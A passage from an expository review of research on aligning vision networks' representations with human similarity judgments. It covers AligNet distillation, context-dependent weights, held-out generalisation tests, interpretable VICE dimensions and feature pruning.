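The fit differs from the earlier ones in its targets. A recorded choice shows which pair one person considered most similar, but not how close the decision was. The team used VICE to estimate the probability of each possible answer. If VICE gives 0.6 for lizard and dog, 0.3 for lizard and fern and 0.1 for dog and fern, the teacher should reproduce all three numbers instead of becoming certain about the first. The loss for one triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

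Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability from VICE, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Fitting raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

The team then ran the teacher on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs and clustered the photographs by their transformed features. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and a third from another. For every triplet, the teacher produced three probabilities, known as soft labels. These labels are predictions of human judgments, and nobody checked them individually.

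Finally, the team retrained other networks, the students, to reproduce the soft labels from their own features. The objective for a student with weights θ is

average of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p now comes from the teacher, q comes from the student, and θ₀ holds the student's original weights. The second term discourages the student from moving far from what it had learned before. A typical student, ViT-B, has about 87 million weights, all of which can change.

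The team also fitted an affine transform to each student without retraining it, and tried retraining the students with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. Accuracy on THINGS was as follows:

| Student | Unmodified | Affine transform only | Retrained, unfitted teacher | Retrained, AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet classifier | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8% | 56.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
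| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

The column for the unfitted teacher shows that copying SigLIP alone does not produce the match. The students also needed the structure that the teacher's transform, fitted to human choices, had brought out.

Retraining added only one point to what the transform alone achieved for SigLIP, but 15 points for the ImageNet classifier. A transform could therefore already recover nearly all the structure that AligNet teaches from SigLIP's original representations. The ImageNet classifier must have acquired much of that structure during retraining, from a teacher model trained on millions of captioned images.

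If a fitted transform brings out a distinction, the original features must have contained some trace of it. A high score after retraining, however, shows that the network can learn the distinction but is little evidence of what it represented before. The clearest evidence for this is a network trained on AligNet's soft labels from random starting weights, which matched people on THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students.

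Retraining also avoided some of the accuracy loss that transforms can cause on fine distinctions. On the fine triplets of Levels, the affine transform lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 46.0% to 42.7%, while AligNet raised it to 60.0%. The teacher had not been trained on human judgments about such fine distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the students benefited from combining people's broad categories with SigLIP's own fine structure. DINOv1, which already did well on these triplets, scored 62.9% before and after retraining.

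### Weights that change with the context

After fitting or retraining, each pair of images still has one fixed similarity, whereas people's judgments shift with the context. Born and colleagues replaced the fixed M with a matrix that depends on a context image c:

s(x, y | c) = xᵀM_c y, where M_c = B_cᵀB_c.

Here x and y are feature vectors after an affine transform and rescaling to length 1. A single linear layer takes the features of the context image and produces B_c, a matrix with 16 or 32 rows and one column per feature, so only 16 or 32 linear combinations of features can affect the similarity in any one context. M_c is symmetric, so the similarity can change with the context but not with the order of x and y.

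For networks with 768 features, the added layer has roughly 9 or 19 million weights, depending on the number of rows. The fit used about one million triplets. Penalties pull both the affine transform and M_c towards the identity, which brings the similarity measure closer to the plain cosine.

Born and colleagues report a gain of up to 15% over a model with an affine transform and no context. For a SigLIP network already retrained with AligNet, accuracy rose nine percentage points, from 59.5% to 68.5%. These scores come from a different task and are not comparable with those on THINGS.

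Some of the gain may come from how Born and colleagues constructed the triplets from Roads and Love's ImageNet judgments. Each triplet consists of the two images that a person chose as most like a query image and one image that the person rejected. The query serves as context, and the rejected image is treated as the correct odd one out. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen images are like each other, which nobody judged.

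The correct answer is therefore always an image that someone had rejected as less similar to the query. A model could do well by finding the image least similar to the query, without changing how it compares the other two. The formula allows this, because one row of B_c could copy the query's features. The similarity of two images would then include the product of their similarities to the query, which is large when both resemble it. The model without context does not receive the query as input, so it cannot use this shortcut. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed model that picks as its answer whichever image is least similar to the query.

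With context-dependent weights, the original SigLIP reached 68.2%, almost as high as the version retrained with AligNet. The original ImageNet classifier reached only 53.9%, compared with 67.2% after AligNet, so letting the weights vary with context did not make up for what its features lacked.

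## Testing whether the fitted improvement holds on new images

Fitting a transform to a set of human judgments almost always improves the match with those judgments, so the improvement means little until researchers test the transform on other judgments. These tests range from new pairings of the photographs used for fitting to new photographs, new kinds of object and different tasks.

### Why a fit to the training images proves nothing

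Stack the feature vectors of n images as the rows of a table X, with one column for each of the p features. The transformed similarities of all pairs are then the entries of XMXᵀ. Suppose there are no more images than features, and no image's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, so that X has full row rank. Now choose any target table K, as long as some set of points has the entries of K as its dot products (K is then called positive semidefinite). Setting

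M = X⁺K(X⁺)ᵀ,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, gives XMXᵀ = K exactly, because XX⁺ is the identity matrix.

Each column of X⁺ is a detector for one image. Its dot product is 1 with that image's features and 0 with every other image's. M can use these detectors to give each pair of images its similarity in K. This works with any features that allow a detector for each image.

For example, three images might have these meaningless features: lizard (1, 1, 0), dog (0, 1, 1) and fern (1, 0, 1). Every pair has a dot product of 1, so the features make no pair more similar than another. The direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) works as a lizard detector, because it gives 1 for the lizard and 0 for the other two, and similar detectors exist for the dog and the fern. A transform built from these detectors can put the lizard next to either the dog or the fern. A photograph of a gecko with the features (1,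 1, 1) would score 0.5 on all three detectors, so the transform would place it by combining the positions of the lizard, dog and fern in equal parts.

THINGS has 1,854 classes with one judged photograph each, and VGG's penultimate layer has 4,096 features. Even if random numbers replaced VGG's features, some matrix M would almost certainly turn them into an exact copy of SPoSE's similarity matrix, with the same 64% accuracy on human choices. The penalty on large entries in M keeps real fits away from such extreme solutions, but the training score does not show how much the fit has memorised.

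The proof doesn't cover transforms with one weight per feature, but these can also fit noise. Peterson and colleagues fitted 4,096 such weights for VGG, and each image set has 7,140 ratings. Without a penalty, the weights would explain about 4,096/7,140, or 57%, of the variance in those ratings even if the features were unrelated to the ratings. That is almost as much as VGG's unmodified features explained for animals, the image set on which they did best.

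### New pairs and new photographs

Peterson and colleagues therefore fitted the weights on five sixths of the pairs and scored them on the rest. But the same photographs appeared in both the training and test pairs. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, about 99 of which were used for training. If people rated one lizard photograph as unlike everything else, the regression could learn this from the 99 pairs and apply it to the other 20 without learning anything about lizards in general.

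As a control, Peterson and colleagues repeated the procedure so that no photograph appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the reliability of the human ratings, followed by the share of their variance that VGG explained.

| Image set | Human reliability | Unmodified | Fitted, new pairs | Fitted, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
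| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Fitting still helped with new photographs on all six sets, but by much less than with new pairs. On average, it raised the score from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs but only to 0.49 for new photographs, which is about 40% of the improvement. For furniture, the score for new pairs was as high as the ratings allowed, but it fell by almost half for new photographs. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, because testing on new photographs requires discarding every pair that mixes a training photograph with a test one.

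The 90.3% accuracy that Attarian and colleagues reported for bird photographs also comes from new comparisons of photographs used in training. All their models did worse on new photographs, though the unrestricted matrix was still the best. Even this test was fairly lenient, because with 13 photographs per species, a random selection of test photographs would mostly show species that were also in the training photographs.

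THINGS allows a stricter split because each new photograph is also a new class. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues assigned two thirds of the classes to training and one third to testing, and kept only triplets whose three images were all in the same set. This discarded two thirds of the human choices and left about 54,000 for testing. The fitted accuracies given earlier come from this split, so they can't come from memorising answers about the test images.

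Information about the test images can still leak through the target of the fit. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried predicting the VICE dimensions from each network's features, and this gave slightly higher odd-one-out accuracy than fitting the choices directly. They suspect this is because VICE had learned from choices about all the images, including the test ones. A transform fitted to VICE's predictions therefore needs a version of VICE trained without the test images.

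Fitting doesn't help every set of features on new images. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, fitted weights improved the match with human judgments for most of the late layers, but not for the early and intermediate ones.

### Shuffled features

Peterson and colleagues also checked for overfitting by scrambling the predictors, which are the products of the two photographs' features. They shuffled the products between pairs, so that the rating for lizard and dog might go with the products for two other animals. They also shuffled the products within each pair, and then both ways at once. The explained variance on held-out pairs was below 0.01 in all three cases.

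This check shows that the method does not find patterns in noise, but it can't detect leakage through shared photographs. After shuffling between pairs, the lizard's pairs no longer share the lizard's features, so the regression can't use those features to identify the photograph. The real predictors also passed this check, but they lost more than half of their improvement on new photographs.

*Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), a preliminary study by the same team, used a shuffle better suited to detecting leakage. It gave each photograph the whole feature vector of another photograph, chosen at random. The lizard might then have a zebra's features, but it would keep them in every pair. A regression tested on new pairs could still benefit from training on other pairs with the same photographs, and any score above zero would measure that advantage.

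### New kinds of object

A transform that captured how people judge similarity in general should carry over from one kind of object to another. Peterson and colleagues tested this by fitting weights to each image set and scoring them on the other five. The variance explained ranged from 2%, for weights fitted to animals and tested on furniture, to 41%, for weights fitted to the mixed set and tested on animals. All 30 combinations did worse than VGG's unmodified features. Even weights fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variance for vegetables, about half as much as the unmodified features did.

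Peterson and colleagues expected this, because 120 photographs of one kind of object provide information about only a few of the 4,096 features. The penalty probably made the problem worse by shrinking weights towards zero. In a fit to fruit, for example, it shrinks the weight of a feature that responds to wheels, so that feature contributes little when the weights are tested on automobiles. Pulling the weights towards a common positive value, as the later gLocal transform does with its matrix, would have kept more of the network's original match with human judgments.

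Fitting one set of weights to all six image sets worked better and doubled the explained variance from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues then left out one set at a time and reported that the other five predicted it about equally well. If correct, this would be strong evidence, because the training data would contain no photographs resembling the test ones. But the numbers are odd:

| Image set | Unmodified | Best weights from one other set | Weights from its own set, new pairs | Reported score when left out |
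|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The score for fruits exceeds both the reliability of the fruit ratings, 0.57, and the score of weights fitted to fruits. A score can exceed the reliability, since reliability usually compares one noisy set of ratings with another. It is harder to explain why weights fitted to photographs of animals, cars and furniture should predict the fruit ratings better than weights fitted to photographs of fruit. For animals, the reported score is lower than the score of the unmodified features.

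The last two columns also run in opposite orders, so the sets that are easiest to predict have the lowest scores when left out. This would be expected if each score measured the fit to the five remaining sets instead of the prediction of the sixth. Leaving out animals, the easiest set, would then lower the score, and leaving out fruits or vegetables would raise it. This would also explain why all the scores are close to 0.60, the result for all six sets together. The explanation is a conjecture, because Peterson and colleagues give the same numbers in the preprint and the journal version and describe them in both as predictions of the set left out. Until someone repeats the analysis, the table is weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of object.

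### New datasets and tasks

The transforms fitted to THINGS carry over much better. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied them unchanged to the photographs that Cichy and colleagues and King and colleagues had used, without any human answers from those studies. The match improved substantially in both cases. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler and colleagues give these Spearman correlations for three versions of CLIP, before and after applying the transform, and include Peterson's ratings as a third test:

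| Network | King arrangements | Cichy arrangements | Peterson ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.386 → 0.650 | 0.557 → 0.721 | 0.364 → 0.701 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.355 → 0.638 | 0.363 → 0.732 | 0.260 → 0.688 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on two billion captioned images | 0.292 → 0.620 | 0.395 → 0.735 | 0.314 → 0.689 |

The photographs, participants and task all differ from those in THINGS, so the transform must have captured something more general than how people choose the odd one out. The gLocal versions, which preserve each image's neighbours, came within 0.03 of these scores.

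THINGS probably transfers better than Peterson's image sets because its 1,854 classes cover far more kinds of object. That breadth also makes the test less demanding, because most everyday objects in the other studies probably resemble a THINGS class, so the new photographs mostly show familiar kinds of object. The arrangements also depend heavily on broad categories. King's set has only three photographs per category, so just 144 of its 10,296 pairs (1.4%) show two objects of the same category. A transform that blurs the differences between cats can still do well on such data. Peterson's ratings mostly compare objects of one kind, so they test fine distinctions better.

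Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the gLocal transform on tasks that involve no similarity judgments. One was anomaly detection, in which a program receives examples of one class and has to flag images that don't belong to it. Here, the program measured how far each image was from the nearest examples. The standard score is the probability that a random image from outside the class is rated more anomalous than a random image from inside it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the transform raised the average score from 90.2% to 95.2%. It did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet.

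To test whether the human answers mattered, the team refitted the transform to deliberately wrong answers, replacing each person's odd one out with another image from the triplet. The new transform either changed nothing or made the features substantially worse for these tasks. Random answers would have been a more neutral control, because systematically wrong answers still contain information that pushes the features away from human judgments.

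### Learning new categories

Peterson and colleagues ran a more indirect test with 2,880 people, who made no similarity judgments. They collected 120 new photographs for each of their six image sets and computed the similarities from VGG's features, with and without the weights they had already fitted. A clustering program used these similarities to divide each set into two, three or four groups. Participants saw one photograph at a time, pressed a key to guess its group, and learned whether they were right. If the fitted similarities are closer to people's own, the groups based on them should be easier to learn.

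People classified the photographs more accurately when the groups came from the fitted similarities (F = 66.28, p < 0.0001), and the advantage grew fastest in the early trials. For example, when the animals were divided into three groups, the fitted version separated primates from four-legged animals and no longer grouped small land animals with sea creatures.

The same procedure had the opposite effect on SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed summaries of edges and local patterns. Groups based on these features were harder to learn overall, and fitting the features to the human ratings made the groups even harder to learn. (The paper's text gives an F value of 65.22 for this reversal, but that number comes from another row of its table. The correct value is 645.71, which supports the same conclusion.) Since the ratings and the fitting method were the same, this control shows that fitting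 alone doesn't make groups easier to learn, so VGG's features must have contributed something that SIFT and HOG lacked.

Part of the effect could still come from the fitted similarities producing less even groups, because the statistical analysis does not adjust for group size. If two groups each contain 60 photographs, always pressing the same key gives 50% accuracy, but if they contain 90 and 30, it can give 75%.

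### Untrained networks

The results for SIFT and HOG show how well the transform works with simpler features, but not how much of the improvement requires a trained network. Measuring that would require fitting the same transform to a network with random weights and scoring it on new images. No published study seems to have done this with human similarity judgments.

The closest evidence comes from a brain-imaging study, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, in which Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine network designs with brain scans of 24 people who looked at 62 images. They measured the similarity of the activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. For each design, they tested a trained network and a copy with random weights.

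Storrs and colleagues reduced every layer to its 100 main directions of variation, which they found using 3,020 other photographs. They then gave each direction a weight that could not be negative, combined the layers in the same way, and tested the result on images and people that had played no part in the fitting. These are the average shares of the explainable variance:

| | Directions not reweighted | Directions reweighted |
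|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Fitting improved the random networks too, even on new images and new people. Improvement on new images therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the relevant information during training. But fitting added only 0.09 to the random networks and about 0.29 to the trained ones, so most of the benefit depended on what the networks had learned.

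The proportions could be quite different for similarity judgments. Twenty of the 62 images were human faces, and 100 weights per layer allow much less adjustment than a full matrix with millions of entries. Running the random baseline on THINGS would be straightforward and would show how much of CLIP's 14-point gain an untrained network can match.

### Ranking networks by their scores on new images

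Fitting also reduces the differences between networks. Storrs and colleagues found that their nine trained networks differed clearly before reweighting, but afterwards differed no more than individual people do. A high score on new images may therefore be weak evidence of which network is most like people.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by simulating experiments in which they knew which network was correct. They fitted a full matrix to each of 20 networks using 4.5 million THINGS choices. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial odd-one-out answers, with enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as human answers. Finally, they refitted all 20 networks from scratch, including the one that had generated the answers, and tested them on new images. If held-out accuracy identifies the right model, the network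 that generated the answers should score highest.

With a few thousand training triplets, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 triplets it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, since one version of CLIP often ranked above the network that had generated the data. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so unequal numbers of parameters were not the main cause.

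The networks that fitting had changed most were the hardest to identify from their own answers. When Avitan and Golan fitted only one weight per feature, or none, they identified the right network more reliably, but the networks predicted people's real choices less well. When they fitted a full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real data, and none was significantly better than all the others.

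More data of the same kind would probably not settle which network is best, because accuracy in the simulations levelled off. Avitan and Golan suggest instead choosing images on which the fitted networks disagree. Many random triplets, such as two animals and a truck, have an obvious answer that all the fitted networks are likely to get right.

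## Comparing the dimensions behind human and network similarity

A correlation or an odd-one-out accuracy measures how well two similarity matrices agree, but doesn't show what makes the objects similar. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* points out that a dog may be more similar to a cow than to a car because of animacy, naturalness, size, shape or something else. If every animal in an image set were brown, a network that grouped images by colour could match people who grouped them by kind.

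A low score is just as ambiguous, because people and a network can use the same dimensions but weight them differently. Suppose both use two dimensions, animals and greenness. A green lizard has a value of 1 on both, a dog only on animals, a fern only on greenness, and a brick on neither. If people give animals a weight of 3 and greenness a weight of 1, and the network does the reverse, the two similarity matrices have a correlation of only 0.45. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, warn that correlating whole matrices can understate a match for this reason.

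An overall score can also fail to reveal dimensions that contribute little to the matrix. In the simulations of *Similarity-based representation factorization*, correlating a noisy matrix with a minor dimension that had helped generate it often failed to detect that dimension. Splitting the matrix into dimensions and then testing each one could detect it at much higher levels of noise.

### Treating a network as a participant

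Mahner and colleagues gave VGG-16, a version of the VGG classifier, the same task as people and analysed both sets of answers in the same way:

1. They computed VGG-16's penultimate-layer features for 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS class.
2. They drew 20 million random triplets and used the dot products of the features to find the network's odd one out in each.
3. They fitted VICE, the sparse embedding method described earlier, to these choices and separately to the 4.7 million human ones. Each fit started with 150 dimensions and dropped those it did not need.
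4. They matched each human dimension with the network dimension whose values correlated most strongly with it.

This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Similarities rebuilt from the 70 dimensions explained 84% of the variance in VGG-16's original similarities, so the embedding is a fair summary of the layer. But the simulated choices, like odd-one-out accuracy, don't reflect the size of the gaps between similarities.

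The overall correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.55, so each explains about 30% of the variance in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of about 0.80, and the correlations for the remaining pairs declined gradually.

To test whether a few good matches produced most of the agreement, Mahner and colleagues added the network dimensions one at a time, from best matched to worst, and rebuilt the similarity matrix after each addition. They needed 40 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance in the human matrix that the network's dimensions can explain. The agreement therefore involves much more than a few broad groups such as animals and food.

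### Semantic and visual dimensions

Two members of the laboratory then rated every dimension by looking at the images with the highest values on it, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether it was semantic (about what things are), visual (about how they look), a mixture of the two or unclear. They also judged whether it reflected one concept, several or none that they could identify. They agreed on 82% of the first judgments and 90% of the second, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

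Most human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 had larger shares of visual dimensions, such as "round", and of mixed ones, such as "green and organic". Dimensions that the raters could not interpret accounted for 8.0% of the network's embedding, compared with 3.8% of the human embedding.

In their preprint, Mahner and colleagues report the same visual bias in ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. The bias was smaller in CLIP, but still present despite its training on captions. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the penultimate layer.

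The raters' expectations could have influenced these labels, so the team checked them against a text embedding, which represents words as numbers learned only from text. Such an embedding should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones, and it did. For the human dimensions, it separated the two kinds with up to 90% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each kind).

Another possible explanation was that THINGS participants had been told to focus on the object, while VGG-16 processes the whole photograph. The team therefore showed 300 triplets to two new groups and told one to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. The two groups' choices had a correlation of 0.872, statistically indistinguishable from the consistency of 0.874 within the object group. However, neither group was told to judge appearance, an instruction that could have made their choices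 more visual. The results show how people answer an open question about similarity, not that human vision itself relies less on appearance. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people recognise objects with a similar visual bias.

### Matching labels, different members

When two dimensions have a correlation of 0.80, 36% of their variance is unshared. To see what the unshared part consisted of, Mahner and colleagues looked for images that scored high on a human dimension but low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse.

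One matched pair of dimensions was for animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, including some that had very low values on the network's dimension. The network's dimension was also high for cages, mesh and natural objects other than animals. A pair for string differed in a similar way. The network's dimension included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

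Standard methods for inspecting networks had not revealed these differences. To apply them, the team first fitted a regression that predicted each dimension from VGG-16's features, so that they could calculate its value for any new image. They then tried three methods:

- **Heat maps.** Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted regions that fitted the dimensions' labels.
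- **Generated images.** The team used the image generator StyleGAN-XL to make 100,000 images, picked those with the highest values on a dimension, and adjusted them to raise the values further. The results also fitted the labels.
- **Edited photographs.** They changed one property at a time, for example by turning a white toilet black, and the values mostly changed as the labels predicted.

All three methods made the network's dimensions look more like human ones than the direct comparison did, probably because they concentrate on images that already seem to fit a dimension's label. An image generated to have the highest possible "animal" value can look like an animal even if many images of real animals have low values and some images of cages have high ones.

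The same caution applies to comparisons with newer models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who separately fitted 66 dimensions to the choices of people, a language model and a model that handles both images and text. The models' dimensions had sensible labels, such as "animal-related", and aligned strongly with the human ones. VGG-16's animal dimension also had a sensible label, so it is worth checking which objects the newer models' dimensions leave out.

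### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues next measured how much each dimension mattered to individual choices. For each triplet, they calculated the probability of a choice from the full embedding, then recalculated it with one dimension removed. They took the size of the change as that dimension's importance for the triplet.

In the earlier example of a ladybird, a horse and a fire engine, the choice depends mainly on the animal dimension. The full model gives a 72% probability of pairing the ladybird with the horse. Removing the animal dimension lowers this to 21%. Removing redness raises it to 83%, because the ladybird and the fire engine then have nothing in common. Removing the vehicle dimension changes nothing, since only the fire engine has a nonzero value on it.

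The team repeated this for 10 million random triplets and recorded the most important dimension in each. For people, that dimension was usually semantic, and semantic dimensions dominated the choices even more than they dominated the embedding. For VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions mattered more.

In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice even though different dimensions determined their choices. For instance, people might pair a dog with a horse because both are animals, while the network pairs them because both are brown and furry. The two answers would count as a match in an odd-one-out score, but in another triplet the network might pair the horse with a brown leather sofa.

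The method removes dimensions from the fitted embedding, not from the network or from anyone's mind, so it shows only what the embedding's predictions depend on. It can also underestimate the importance of dimensions that overlap. If "animal" and "furry" both favour the same pair, removing either one may change little because the other remains.

### Predicting the human dimensions from network features

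In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether a network's features contain enough information to predict the human dimensions. For each of 45 dimensions that VICE had found in the first THINGS release, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the dimension from the network's features, then tested it on held-out images.

For most networks, the predictions explained more than 70% of the variance in the human dimensions that matter most for people's choices. The predictions were generally worse for the less important dimensions.

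The team also scored the networks separately on each human dimension. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raised the maximum score from the noise ceiling of 67% to 100%. They then assigned each triplet to the dimension on which the chosen pair had the highest combined value. The ladybird and the horse have a combined value of 3 on animals and 1 on redness, so their triplet would count towards animals.

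With the linear transform fitted to human choices, the image-and-text networks and ViT-G/14 did best on almost every dimension, but ImageNet networks did better on a few, including "powdery" and objects found outdoors. The ImageNet networks fell furthest behind on sports-related and royal objects.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these concepts as less important, but the royal dimension ranked seventh of 45, so low importance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Royal or sports-related objects may also look less alike than, say, animals do. Networks could learn what links such objects from captions, but ViT-G/14 also did well after training on class labels without captions. Its three billion training images may have been varied enough to make up for the lack of captions.

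### Present but carrying little weight

These results seem to conflict with those of Mahner and colleagues. A weighted sum of features can predict whether people treat something as an animal, yet the closest network dimension includes cages.

This is partly because a regression, like a classifier's last layer, can make up for a small feature with a large coefficient. A dot product has no such coefficients, so if a feature's values shrink to a tenth of their size in both images, its contribution shrinks to a hundredth. A network can therefore contain a distinction that hardly affects its similarities.

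A regression can also subtract one feature from another. If one feature is high for animals and cages, and another is high for cages and fences, subtracting some of the second from the first gives a better measure of animals. VGG-16's similarities cannot be corrected this way because all its feature values in this comparison are zero or positive, so each shared feature can only make two images more similar.

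In the per-concept scores of Muttenthaler and colleagues, for example, the best ImageNet network matched people better before fitting than ViT-G/14 did on tools, technology, paper and liquids. Yet ViT-G/14's features were better at predicting all 45 human dimensions.

For each model, Sanders and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to place 360 photographs of rocks in eight dimensions, based on the model's similarities. They then rotated and stretched these dimensions to fit eight human ones. The dimensions from ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP matched the human ones well for lightness, grain size and shininess, but their correlations for red–green hue were only 0.01 and 0.09.

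The correlation for hue was 0.32 for GPT-4o, a vision-language model that rated the pairs from 1 to 9. It rose to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues used ten dimensions for GPT-4o instead of eight. Hue evidently affected the model's ratings, but too little for the eight-dimensional version to preserve it. Extra dimensions also make the human dimensions easier to fit, but with 360 photographs, two random dimensions would have raised the correlation very little.

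The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They split the similarity matrix of each of 162 networks into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Online participants then labelled 1,059 of the dimensions. Of the dimensions most specific to one network, 78% had no clear meaning, compared with only 4% of the most widely shared dimensions. Most of the widely shared dimensions (80%) were semantic or mixed.

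The shared dimensions also matched people better. When the team divided each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, the more shared half predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. But how widely a dimension was shared had almost no relation to its importance for reproducing the network's similarity matrix. The team measured importance by removing each dimension and checking how much worse the others reproduced the matrix, and the median correlation within networks was 0.08.

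Networks have semantic dimensions that are relevant to human judgments, but dimensions specific to each network influence its similarities about as much. A transform fitted to human choices can make the similarities match human judgments better by changing the relative influence of these two kinds of dimensions.

### Which features carry the fit

Researchers can also test the balance by deleting features. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2025), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, worked with the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. This layer contains 512 feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. They deleted one map at a time and recalculated the correlation between the network's similarities and Peterson's human ratings. A map's alignment importance is

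importance of map k = ρ(all maps) − ρ(all maps except k),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. A negative value means that the network matches people better without the map.

Truong and colleagues ranked the maps by importance, added them back in that order, and kept the set that correlated best with human judgments on 80% of the image pairs. On the remaining pairs, this pruned network matched people better than the full one in all 12 tests, which covered six image sets and versions of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and Ecoset. In six of the tests, the best set contained fewer than half of the maps. The improvement was smaller when the test photographs were new.

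Pruning only keeps or deletes maps, whereas a fitted transform can also amplify and mix features. In VGG-16, however, deleting one map can alter many features because later layers mix the maps. But pruning also helped in networks that average each map into one feature, so much of the mismatch must come from features that people's judgments do not depend on.

The useful maps differed between kinds of object. Importance scores for fruits correlated with those for vegetables at 0.67 in the ImageNet version and 0.48 in the Ecoset version, but most other pairs of image sets had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. The network has no single group of human-like features that works for every kind of object, which may help explain why weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted to one kind worked so badly on others.

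Truong and colleagues also calculated each map's importance for individual photographs and combined the most important maps into a heat map. The heat maps for vehicles often highlighted the lower part, including the wheels, which helps to tell trucks, motorcycles and trains apart. In one photograph of a monkey, a model of human gaze predicted that the face would draw people's eyes, but the face was not important for the match with people's similarity ratings.

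Features that matter for similarity also do not necessarily matter for classification. For 57 correctly classified animal photographs, the maps of importance for similarity and for classification had an average correlation of 0.28.

The heat maps are less well supported than the pruning results because the team did not test them on held-out judgments. They also depend on the network's training. The ImageNet and Ecoset versions produced similar heat maps for most animals, with a median correlation of 0.80, but the median for vegetables was only 0.56. In every set except animals, the two versions' heat maps correlated below 0.2 for about one photograph in ten.

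## Whether a good fit shows shared concepts or only a fitted readout

When a fitted transform brings a network's similarities close to people's, one explanation is that the network and people share concepts such as "animal". Another is that the features merely contain enough information for a readout trained on human answers to reproduce those answers. The two are easier to compare if we separate three claims about a distinction such as animal versus non-animal:

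- Extraction: a linear function of the network's features can recover the distinction.
- Organisation: the distinction shapes the distances between unmodified features, so that animals lie close to other animals.
- Use: the classifier's answers depend on the distinction and would change if the features lost it.

If a network's similarities match human judgments on new images after a fitted transformation, that is evidence that the relevant information can be extracted from its features. A match without any transformation is evidence that the features are already organised in a similar way to human judgments. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks are an example, since they fitted no weights to human answers. Neither match is evidence that the network uses this information to classify images, because researchers compute both scores from the features without examining what the classifier does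 with them.

A linear readout can recover a distinction that a network doesn't use to classify images. Suppose a small classifier has three features, which measure how animate, leafy and scaly an object looks. A lizard has the values (1, 2, 1), a dog (1, 0, 0) and a fern (0, 2, 0). The logit for "lizard" is four times the scaly value, the logit for "fern" is the leafy value, and the logit for "dog" is always 1. The classifier gets all three images right without using the animate feature, but a linear readout could use that feature to separate the animals from the plant perfectly.

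The distances don't group the animate classes together, since the dot product is 4 for lizard and fern but only 1 for lizard and dog. If we triple the animate feature, the dot product for lizard and dog rises to 9 and the untransformed similarities match people's, but the classifier still ignores the feature. A classifier can also depend heavily on a feature that is too small to affect the distances, if its last layer gives that feature a large coefficient.

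### The case for shared concepts

A linear transform applies the same rule to every image and has no access to human judgments about a new one. If it places a new photograph of a gecko near dogs and away from ferns, the network's features for that photograph must already have contained information that made this placement possible.

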